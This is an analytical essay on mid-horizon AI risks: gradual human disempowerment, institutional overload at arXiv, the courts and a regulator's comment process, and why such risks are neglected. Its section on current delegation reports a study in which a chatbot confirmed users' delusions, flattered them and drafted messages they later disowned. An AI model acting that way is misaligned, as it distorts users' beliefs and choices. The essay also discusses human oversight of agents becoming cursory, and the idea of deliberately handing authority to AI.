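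Most people own few shares, so their protection would have to come from taxes and transfers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people use the state to make up for their lost economic power, they become more dependent on it just as it comes to need them less, a trap they call shifting the burden. According to the critique, much of this is right, but it would probably leave a small group of owners and officials in charge. Its guess, from self-described rough notes, is that the disempowerment of everyone, with AI that does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Still, I find no good explanation in Kulveit and colleagues' paper of how the last few powerful people would lose control over AI that did what they wanted.

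AI could more effectively pursue incentives that already harm people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence public policy and attitudes, and an industry with tireless AI lobbyists and advertisers might be even more successful. Culture could also lose an old safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear with them, but one that machines produced and spread could outlive its human followers. The critique agrees that this danger is new, but replies that people with money would still choose what to read and watch, and would tend to copy those who were visibly doing well.

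In the last step, these failures reinforce one another until people can't command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative version, in which people live comfortably but have little influence, from an absolute one, in which they struggle to get food or land. Whether this is a mid-horizon risk depends partly on timing. Duvenaud expects life to look good at first, perhaps for a long time, and to become frightening only when people and machines compete for something scarce, such as land or power. The paper also quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 40% chance on humanity ceding control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

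That is one person's judgement, and only the start of Critch's range falls before 2034. The early steps of the argument also require much less capable AI than the later ones. Software like today's could be enough to leave the ministry unable to check claims, but an economy could do without people only if machines could do nearly all human work. Someone could therefore reject the argument's conclusion and still worry about the ministry.

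### Would a loyal AI warn us?

If engineers solve the alignment problem in the ordinary sense, so that each AI system does what its user wants and answers honestly, a president could ask whether current policy will leave people powerless and get a truthful answer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this its main objection. Only a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. They deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish anyone who breaks an agreement, and AI could help them reach one. It is therefore unclear why they would compete until none of them had any power.

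Kulveit and colleagues reply that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its own instructions, because anyone who resists the pressure to delegate to AI loses ground to competitors. Duvenaud applies this to elections. He expects politicians to promise to keep humans in charge, but whichever party wins will face the same competition from abroad and have no workable way to slow automation, so voters can replace the government without changing the policy.

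A warning is enough when the person who receives it can afford to act alone. The manager of the office could fix its 36-second reviews without hiring anyone, so a warning from an honest AI would be very useful. An insurance company that required six minutes for every claim would spend ten times as much on review as a rival that allowed 36 seconds. A truthful AI could explain why the extra checking was worthwhile for society, but it couldn't make the company's customers pay for it.

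Much therefore depends on how hard it is to coordinate. A regulator can impose the same rule on every insurer, so coordination there is fairly easy. Two armies, each afraid that the other's weapons will react faster, have no regulator and would need some way to verify that both had kept a human in charge. The objection seems strong for cases like the insurers and much weaker for cases like the armies. Kulveit and colleagues don't say how much of society resembles each, and knowing that would do much to settle the argument.

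People might also prefer not to hear the warning. To make the best case for the paper it criticises, the critique imagines hundreds of companies selling AI products to customers who like flattery and dislike bad news about the long term. Honest systems are available in this scenario, but most people ignore them. The critique describes this version as more convincing than expected.

### What people delegate now

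A study by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom (including Duvenaud) also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers some evidence about how people respond to flattering or controlling advice. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They regard people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

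Severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In some of the relationship conversations, users asked dozens of times what to say and appeared to send Claude's messages word for word.

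The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, they found signs that the user had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% they found signs that the user had adopted false beliefs. Some users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These are the clearest cases of lost authority in the data on current use, but each involves one person, who could decide differently the next day. The true number is probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

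The ratings are only moderately reliable. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human rating, but a classifier could meet that standard while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones. The study also examined single conversations, which can't show whether someone's judgement declined over months or whether an office stopped checking its software.

User ratings also support the worry about flattery. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Their share of rated conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who left ratings could explain that. Users who approve soon after a conversation might not approve later, but a company that trained its models on such ratings could end up rewarding the behaviour that worried the researchers.

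AI agents, which can take actions such as running code or sending messages, show delegation more directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

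Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These figures measure nominal authority better than effective authority, because a person who approves an action in one second counts as involved just as much as one who studies it for six minutes.

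The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People delegated more because the agent worked better, as they should if they can still recognise its failures. Programming is also relatively safe to delegate because programmers can test code and often reverse a bad change.

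Other figures show only heavy use. In a later analysis of about 235,000 people, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026. That percentage doesn't show how much authority engineers had over the code. Engineers who wrote none of it could still have full authority if they decided what to build and could spot a bad design, or they could have very little.

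The same difficulty arises with politicians. The Washington Times (2025) reported that after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged using AI in office, critics objected that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT". Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for such systems, but a leader who asks for a second opinion and then ignores it has delegated nothing. To tell whether authority had moved to the AI, an observer would need to know how often its advice changed the leader's decision and whether the leader could have recognised bad advice. An office could test its reviewers more easily, by mixing known errors into their files and counting how many they caught.

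### The dispute over a deliberate handover

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever hand authority to AI on purpose. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November (Mills, 2026), cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said that some employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and thought that in many cases it should. The employees' argument, which resembles the case for self-driving cars, is that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so will lead to more deaths.

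Mills also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when discussing life-critical decisions. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

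Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but thinks it often desirable for AI to carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also thought some uses might have to slow down or stop, and accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the rivals' stated positions were fairly close. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

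The episode is evidence of what some influential people expect or want, but it doesn't show that any authority has changed hands. It matters for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues because people who think a handover is desirable are unlikely to resist it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* openly defends that view, arguing that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. The office whose software improved until it hardly needed review shows how this could be right. But someone has to check that the software is that good, and keep checking as circumstances change, which takes a skill that people lose when their reviews become cursory.

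Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task works well for a proposal to replace a parliament with an AI system, but less well for the welfare ministry. Assessing one disability claim is a task, but software that effectively settles every claim also determines who gets the benefit, whatever the law intended. A ban on government by AI wouldn't affect the ministry, since nobody there asked the software to govern. A rule that did affect it would have to cover administrative details, such as how many cases officials must assess without the software's recommendation and who pays for their time.

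## How could AI weaken institutions within a few years?

The welfare ministry lost its ability to check claims because of its own decisions about software and hiring. Outsiders' use of AI can also weaken institutions. Courts, regulators and scientific archives have to check whatever strangers send them, and until recently preparing a submission took a fair amount of work.

AI could weaken institutions in three main ways. First, it could overload them by making submissions much easier to produce but not to check. Second, it could reduce trust in them. If documents and comments stop being good evidence that a real person did, saw or wanted something, people have reason to doubt decisions that rely on them. Third, institutions could lose the staff and expertise they need to notice and correct their own mistakes. One problem can lead to another, for instance if overworked checkers quit, but they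 need different remedies. The evidence for overload is much stronger than the evidence for lost expertise.

### Overload at arXiv

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators don't referee the papers, but they do check that each one is real research of interest to the field. As Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains, there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few people far above it. The effort of writing protected the moderators' time, although nobody had designed it to.

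Boboris gives these monthly totals, from which the growth rates follow:

| September | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | about 10% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | about 40% |

arXiv was growing long before AI could write a passable paper, so AI can't be responsible for all of the increase. If submissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, September 2026 would have brought about 24,700 of them. Roughly 4,000 of the additional papers since 2024 therefore look like the old trend, and nearly 16,000 look new. AI probably accounts for most of the new ones, but the totals don't distinguish careless papers from good ones that AI helped someone finish sooner.

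arXiv's moderators object to careless submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time. Better papers can then wait days or weeks. arXiv also reports more very narrow papers and more cases of authors splitting one study into several articles.

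Even a small excess of work can cause long delays. Suppose moderators can handle 1,000 papers a week and 1,050 arrive each week. The backlog is only 50 papers after the first week, which hardly anyone notices, but after 20 weeks it is 1,000 papers and a new one waits a week. The wait keeps growing until fewer papers arrive or checking gets faster. Moderators could keep up by checking less carefully, but then the archive would accept many papers that nobody had properly checked.

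arXiv has mostly chosen to admit less. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. In January 2026 arXiv began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, where an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted AI slop. Then, on 1 October, it limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

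Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October. This is weak evidence that the cap failed, because October is a day longer than September and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. The total is also a poor measure of success, since the cap could stop a few people from taking up most of the moderators' time even while many others sent in one paper each.

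The cap applies only to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them.

It also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record. Someone who uses AI to do sound research quickly has to wait like everyone else. The endorsement rule is probably harder on outsiders, who are less likely to know an established author. arXiv still works, and it changed its rules four times in about a year, so I would say it is adapting, though in ways that burden honest researchers. Whether that is enough will depend on what happens when the stopgap ends.

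### Lawsuits without lawyers

Courts have less freedom to turn people away. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in American federal courts. People without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases for years, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* puts the number of such cases that year at 41,490, nearly twice the average before AI, even though filing costs $405.

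The extra cases also seem to take more work. Shah and Levy found that they are "heavier", with more motions for judges to handle, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, across about 2.8 million filings, and it remained after adjusting for the earlier trend.

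The rise is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* says that Shah and Levy's data can't prove that AI caused it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes the same point in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, and suggests that consumer debt and defaults could also be sending people to court. Filings by people without lawyers rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession.

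That comparison suggests that hard times don't fully explain the increase, because a rise of 13% over six years is much smaller than a near doubling. Shah and Levy also found that the recent increase occurred mainly in cases that rely on formulaic documents, where a chatbot would help most. But those cases include consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, which debt would also increase. Debt is a less likely explanation for the growth in civil rights complaints. AI is probably a major cause, though these studies don't establish how much of the increase it explains.

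More lawsuits aren't necessarily a sign of decline, either. Some of the people suing without a lawyer presumably had good claims but couldn't afford one, and the courts now work better for them. Overload would cause longer waits or more careless judgments, and the share of cases without lawyers measures neither. Shah and Levy warn only that a surge "could overwhelm" courts. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that judges in a new group called the Judicial AI Consortium want courts to manage cases differently rather than restrict access. On this evidence, federal courts haven't failed, but it is too early to say that they have adapted.

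### Twenty thousand emails

A case in Southern California shows how AI could damage trust in public consultation. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules meant to phase out gas-powered appliances. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, which a spokesperson called an unusually high number.

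A Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech found that the comments came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. When the district's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written or didn't know about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026).

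A regulator treats a comment as evidence partly because somebody cared enough to write it. The main problem with comments written by software is that the regulator can't easily tell whether 20,000 emails represent 20,000 worried residents or one paying client. People who wrote their own comments also lose influence, because their messages are hard to distinguish from the rest.

It is unclear how much of the campaign was fake. Three denials mean little unless we know how many people the staff contacted. A resident who knowingly let CiviClick send a message was expressing a real opinion, like someone who signs a preprinted postcard. The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the board, while GovTech says they may have. Some members might have opposed the rules anyway, though two changed votes would have reversed the result.

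Fake comments are also older than chatbots. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about internet rules in 2017 were fake. AI makes such campaigns cheaper and varies the wording, so officials can't spot them just by looking for identical comments.

Of the three cases, this comes closest to a failure, because the investigation appeared only after the vote. A cheap partial remedy would be for staff to contact 200 randomly chosen senders before a vote. If 60 denied having written, the board would know to discount the total heavily. The board could also consider the arguments in the comments instead of the number of comments, which was never a measure of public opinion.

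### Losing the people who correct mistakes

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the much broader claim that AI damages institutions because of how it is designed, even if nobody intends any harm. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, more than a particular court or hospital.

Their argument relies on "affordances", the features of an object that suggest how to use it. A coffee mug, for example, is suited to being lifted to the mouth. Hartzog and Silbey think AI has three harmful affordances:

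- **Expertise.** AI's output looks accurate, which encourages people to hand over skilled work. Their own skills then deteriorate, and they spend their time repairing the software's mistakes.
- **Decisions.** Automating a choice removes the moments when somebody might have stopped to think, objected or taken responsibility.
- **Isolation.** People who consult a machine have fewer of the conversations through which colleagues come to trust one another and share a purpose.

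An institution affected in these ways might look healthy for years, because it could keep doing its usual work until circumstances changed and it had to adapt. Hartzog and Silbey fear that institutions will lose the ability to adapt, and they illustrate that ability with the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio. After the polio vaccine succeeded, the charity took up birth defects and infant mortality instead. Somebody had to recognise that the old purpose was gone and persuade others to adopt a new one.

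This accurately describes what happened to the imaginary welfare ministry, but it fits arXiv and the courts less well, because their extra work came from outsiders who used AI. If arXiv's moderators had refused to use chatbots, they would still have received 40,363 papers in September. They might even need AI to keep up.

The claim that AI does this by design also seems too strong. Hartzog and Silbey discuss Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson's proposal for using AI safely in a bureaucracy, which would keep named people accountable, make sure staff can verify the system's work, and avoid using AI where it would undermine the bureaucracy's legitimacy. They reply that organisations under pressure to save time and money will weaken these safeguards. That may well be true, but it is an argument about incentives, which vary between organisations and which laws can change. It doesn't show that a hospital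 following the proposal would still decline.

Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", but they don't say how quickly institutions would fail or what measurement would prove them wrong. They concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", and that removing AI wouldn't necessarily repair them. According to a Jotwell review of their article, public trust in institutions has fallen in the polls year after year. Lower trust in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that AI had harmed institutions, unless trust fell faster than before or fell most in the places that used AI most.

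For now, lost expertise is the least documented of the three routes. Counting the officials who could still assess a disability claim without software would be much harder than counting arXiv's monthly submissions, and a ministry has little reason to check until something goes wrong.

### How small failures could add up

None of these cases is anywhere near a catastrophe, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains how problems of this size might contribute to one. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until an event triggers a collapse from which society can't recover. The usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an existential catastrophe would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system turning against people.

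If AI gradually wears down a society's resilience, a fairly modest shock could then destroy it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society starts with 100 units of resilience, and that each year AI-related disruptions remove ten units while repairs restore three. After eight years it has 44 left, so a shock of 50 units, which it could have survived at the start, now destroys it. If repairs had restored all ten units each year, it would have survived the same shock.

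In this account, most of the cause precedes the final shock. It differs from the decisive hypothesis, in which the last event is enough by itself, and from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which needs no final shock. It is closer to the "risk factors" that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. When governments expand surveillance, for example, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Although 2040 is outside the mid-horizon window, the rapid and unmanaged deployment of AI in the story begins in the late 2020s, so much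 of the damage would accumulate within that window.

The account depends on failures in different institutions being connected, and the cases above offer only limited support for that. For example, a backlog at arXiv doesn't slow down a court. But the failures do have a common cause, because the same cheap software that writes papers also writes lawsuits and public comments. In a pandemic, a government might need reliable research, quick rulings on emergency powers and a public that believed official notices, all in the same month. If AI had weakened all three, the combined effect could be far worse than that of any one weakness.

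### Resistance and repair

The calculation above also shows that the accumulative account is vulnerable because it depends on the rate of repair. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave most of the repair out. According to Jedlička, their scenarios contain many feedback loops that make a problem worse, but none in which a growing problem provokes a response that slows or reverses it.

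According to Jedlička, people respond less to technology itself than to what they think it means, and they organise around those beliefs. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. These revolts had little lasting effect, but the workers threatened today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Writers have already gone on strike for limits on AI. Countries also differ in their laws and traditions, so one might slide into dependence while another doesn't. Predictions can change the outcome too. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, and a convincing warning that AI will weaken institutions could lead people to protect them.

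Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists, if it is ever built.

The criticism is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path uses a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, although they expect automated security forces to contain it. But Kasirzadeh doesn't explain what causes the recoveries or why they should always be too weak to prevent collapse. Without a reason to think damage will outpace repair, the scenario shows only that collapse is possible.

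arXiv supports Jedlička better than the machine-breakers do. A surge in submissions produced complaints, and the complaints produced new rules within months, without a strike or a riot. The federal courts have at least begun to discuss their response. In Southern California, reporters and advocacy groups exposed the email campaign, which is also a form of corrective feedback, though it came too late for the vote. In none of these cases did the institution slide passively towards collapse.

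An institution could survive every surge of submissions or lawsuits and still end up weaker, because the changes it makes to cope can leave it serving fewer people or serving them less well. arXiv exists to let researchers share their work quickly and openly, and each new rule makes that sharing a little slower or less open. If a court raised its fees in response to a surge of lawsuits, it would protect judges' time by excluding the people who most needed a cheap way to be heard.

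Jedlička accepts that resistance may not save us. Social conflict can turn violent, and a government that suppresses an uprising may emerge stronger. Societies have often corrected themselves, but Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, since past success doesn't guarantee success against AI that can outthink people. Events could also follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them. The paper makes a smooth decline look less likely, but it doesn't estimate how much less likely or show that the alternatives are better.

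The critique is also stronger for damage that people can see, because they respond to it. Overload is easy to see because papers pile up and authors complain about delays. Fake comments are harder to detect, but a reporter can request the records and a regulator can telephone the senders. Lost expertise may produce no complaints from inside the organisation. In the ministry example, claimants could still appeal wrong decisions, but only an official or judge who understood the rules independently of the software could tell that the claimants were right.

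If a country had no experts left, its ministries might borrow some from countries that still had them. That would work best for skills that apply in many countries, such as auditing software, and worst for detailed knowledge of one country's benefit law.

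## Why might risks in the middle be overlooked?

The welfare ministry's software works well today and is far too weak to threaten anyone's survival, so neither presentists nor futurists would have an obvious reason to ask what the ministry will look like in 2031.

### Common ground or a dead zone

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum proposes the "medium-term AI hypothesis", that there is an intermediate period in which AI and its social effects are important from both presentist and futurist perspectives. The less hopeful possibility is a "dead zone", a period too uncertain to interest presentists and too mild to interest futurists.

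The hypothesis has two versions. The normative version holds that both camps, presentists and futurists, should care about the medium term, given what they already value. The empirical version holds that they do care about it, or would if they thought about it. Baum argues mainly for the normative version but considers the empirical one more important, because ending the dispute depends on what people in the two camps actually care about. A survey could test the empirical version. Saeri and colleagues had a panel of 272 experts rate risks for the years up to 2030, and a similar survey could compare presentists' ratings with futurists'.

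The hypothesis is more likely to hold if AI and the problems it causes change slowly. Baum gives the example of autonomous weapons, which in 2020 couldn't adequately tell enemy fighters from civilians. Presentists who worry about that have a reason to care about later weapons that might be able to. Futurists also have a reason to care if those weapons could contribute to an arms race towards human-level AI. A long wait for human-level AI would probably weaken such connections. If it were 500 years away, presentists probably wouldn't be interested in most of the period before it.

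Baum sketched two ways interest might vary over time, one with an overlap and one with a dead zone, and said the curves had no particular basis. The curves below are also assumptions, but putting numbers on them makes the effect of the wait easier to see. Let *t* be the number of years from now, *T* the number of years until human-level AI, and 1 the highest level of interest either camp can have.

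presentist interest = e^(−t/3)

futurist interest = e^(−(T − t)/4)

Presentist interest falls by 63% for every three years further into the future. Futurist interest falls by the same proportion for every four years further back from the arrival of human-level AI. Adding the two gives these low points:

| Years until human-level AI | Year of least combined interest | Presentist interest | Futurist interest | Combined |
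|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 3 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | about 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 20 | about 9 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Combined interest is at least 1 at both ends of the period. In between, it dips slightly if the wait is six years and falls into a dead zone if the wait is 20 years. Every five extra years of waiting roughly halves the lowest point. But the result depends on the assumptions. If presentist interest faded over ten years instead of three, it would still be about 0.41 in year 9, and the dead zone would disappear. Someone who studies biased software because it exists today might lose interest at the faster rate, but someone who studies it because injustice matters might not.

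Some futurists expect extremely capable AI very soon. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk from AI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within "the next year or two". On that view, catastrophe may come so soon that there is hardly a middle period whose risks could be neglected.

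But the curves only show how much people care about a given year, whichever problems they have in mind. A futurist who expects human-level AI in 2032 would care a great deal about 2031, but might spend all of it working on whether anyone could control the AI. Forecasts of earlier human-level AI could therefore fill the dead zone with work on AI takeover while the ministry got no more attention than before.

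Baum found mixed support for the hypothesis. Support was strongest for the institutions that govern AI, because institutions last a long time. The UN Security Council, for example, still has the five permanent members it had in 1945. Similarly, a body that governments set up to deal with today's algorithms might still exist when human-level AI arrives. Support was ambiguous for cooperation among developers. For companies, it depended largely on whether research towards human-level AI would make money along the way.

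### Training and evidence

Another explanation concerns researchers' habits more than their values. Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, describe attention to AI as "bi-modal", with one peak at current problems and another at superintelligence. Technical AI researchers and philosophers are often comfortable with speculation, but superintelligence gives them more elegant theoretical problems than mid-horizon risks do. Most other researchers belong to disciplines that discourage speculation and expect data, which can come only from the present or the past, so they have too little evidence to study mid-horizon risks.

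They admit that this is "a little glib", but it fits some later evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the reasoning behind people's opinions about AI risk, attributes some disagreements to different standards of evidence. The research on American courts also fits, since Shah and Levy could study lawsuits without lawyers once millions of case records showed a change. If empirical researchers generally wait for such records, they will study many mid-horizon risks only after the harm has begun.

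The three organisers tried to get round this by bringing 80 people from many fields together for three days. One group started with navigation apps, which save each driver time but together send traffic through quiet residential streets. The organisers concluded more generally that institutions often serve purposes outside their official mission. Armed forces, for example, give training to young people from poor backgrounds. Software that makes decisions based only on the official mission can damage these other purposes while still succeeding at its assigned task. A single workshop can't show that mixed teams are the answer, but this is a plausible mid-horizon risk that an audit of one app or a theory of superintelligence would be unlikely to reveal.

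### Ranking by the worst case

Researchers and funders also choose problems by how bad they could get, so a risk that would leave a country badly governed for 20 years ranks low among their priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of AI safety, as more interested, all else equal, in developments "that would affect more people and more deeply". They also quote a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with a stated "focus on extreme risks".

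That could be a sensible choice, because extinction would be much worse than bad government, but Loi and colleagues suspect a bias. They describe a chain in which rights violations erode democracy, and the weakened democracy can't coordinate and so fails to stop an existential threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, but that longtermists give it far less attention because short causal chains are easier to model. They accept that the claim of bias still needs empirical research.

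Long chains of events deserve some discount because each additional step might not happen. But analysts who assess each chain separately can underrate their combined risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takeover has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that 20 separate routes through weakened institutions have a 0.5% chance each. Each indirect route looks a tenth as important as takeover, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%. Nobody knows how many such routes there are, and real ones would overlap, so this example only shows how a ranking could go wrong.

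Researchers can respond by describing a slow risk as a possible route to catastrophe. In reply to the argument that safety research should deal only with existential risks, *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) follows Kasirzadeh in arguing that declining shared prosperity and poorer learning could increase polarisation and eventually lead to a catastrophic transition. Kulveit and colleagues likewise present gradual disempowerment as a possible existential catastrophe. They may well be right, but a researcher who expected AI only to make welfare ministries much worse would have a weaker case for money from a funder of work on extreme risks.

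Such funders do sometimes pay for work on mid-horizon risks. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave a grant to the UCLA project that co-sponsored the workshop on navigation apps.

### No victim, no incident and nobody in charge

Derek Mobley could sue Workday because he had applied for jobs and been turned down. The people whom the ministry would wrongly refuse in 2031 can't sue in 2027 because they haven't been refused yet, and nobody can identify them all, since some aren't yet disabled.

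Wide recognition of algorithmic bias and privacy problems came in response to scandals, according to the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*. One scandal involved racial bias in software that rated candidates for parole, and another involved patient data that Britain's Royal Free Hospital had shared with DeepMind. Two examples don't establish a rule, but they suggest that a risk is more likely to be overlooked if it hasn't caused a scandal.

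Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why some harms might never produce a scandal. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply could be sympathetic and within the rules, while the whole series made it harder for the person to consider another explanation. A company that tested replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues call the underestimation of such harms "trajectory neglect", and give three reasons for it:

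- **Salience.** No single event attracts attention or gives reporters something to describe.
- **Attribution.** If a person becomes isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because of the isolation. Both may be true.
- **Measurement.** Researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, and an average can hide a group that suffered.

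They add that a failure with a clear record is easier to "assign to a team" than a slow change, so it fits more easily into a company's routine. Their position paper doesn't measure how much attention either kind of harm gets. It also relies on a large body of research into the gradual effects of social media, and the amount of that research suggests that slow harms can attract plenty of researchers once a product has been in use long enough.

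Some risks also have no single person or organization responsible for them. A parliament can summon the head of a company that sold bad software, but it can't summon a market, which Parson and colleagues thought mid-range AI might steer, among other things. Climate change has no single culprit or triggering event either, yet governments have had a scientific panel on it since 1988. The absence of a culprit probably delays attention more than it prevents it, but in the ministry's case, a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the period when acting would be useful.

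### Short terms and early ignorance

Suppose a minister takes office in 2027 for four years. Paying caseworkers to assess some claims without software would cost money each year, and most of the benefit would go to the next minister. The minister might still do it, but would have little electoral reason to.

Grants can have a similar effect. Gharaibeh (2026), in *When Funding Defines the Need*, observes that development organisations sometimes start with the available grants and then look for a need to match. A project can meet all its targets and close while the need remains. Verhulst (2026), in *Who Gets to Ask?*, argues more broadly that grant calls and review criteria help determine which questions researchers ask. Neither essay is about AI, so they support this explanation only by analogy. The analogy is plausible, since a three-year study that began in 2027 would end before the ministry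 made its first wave of wrong decisions.

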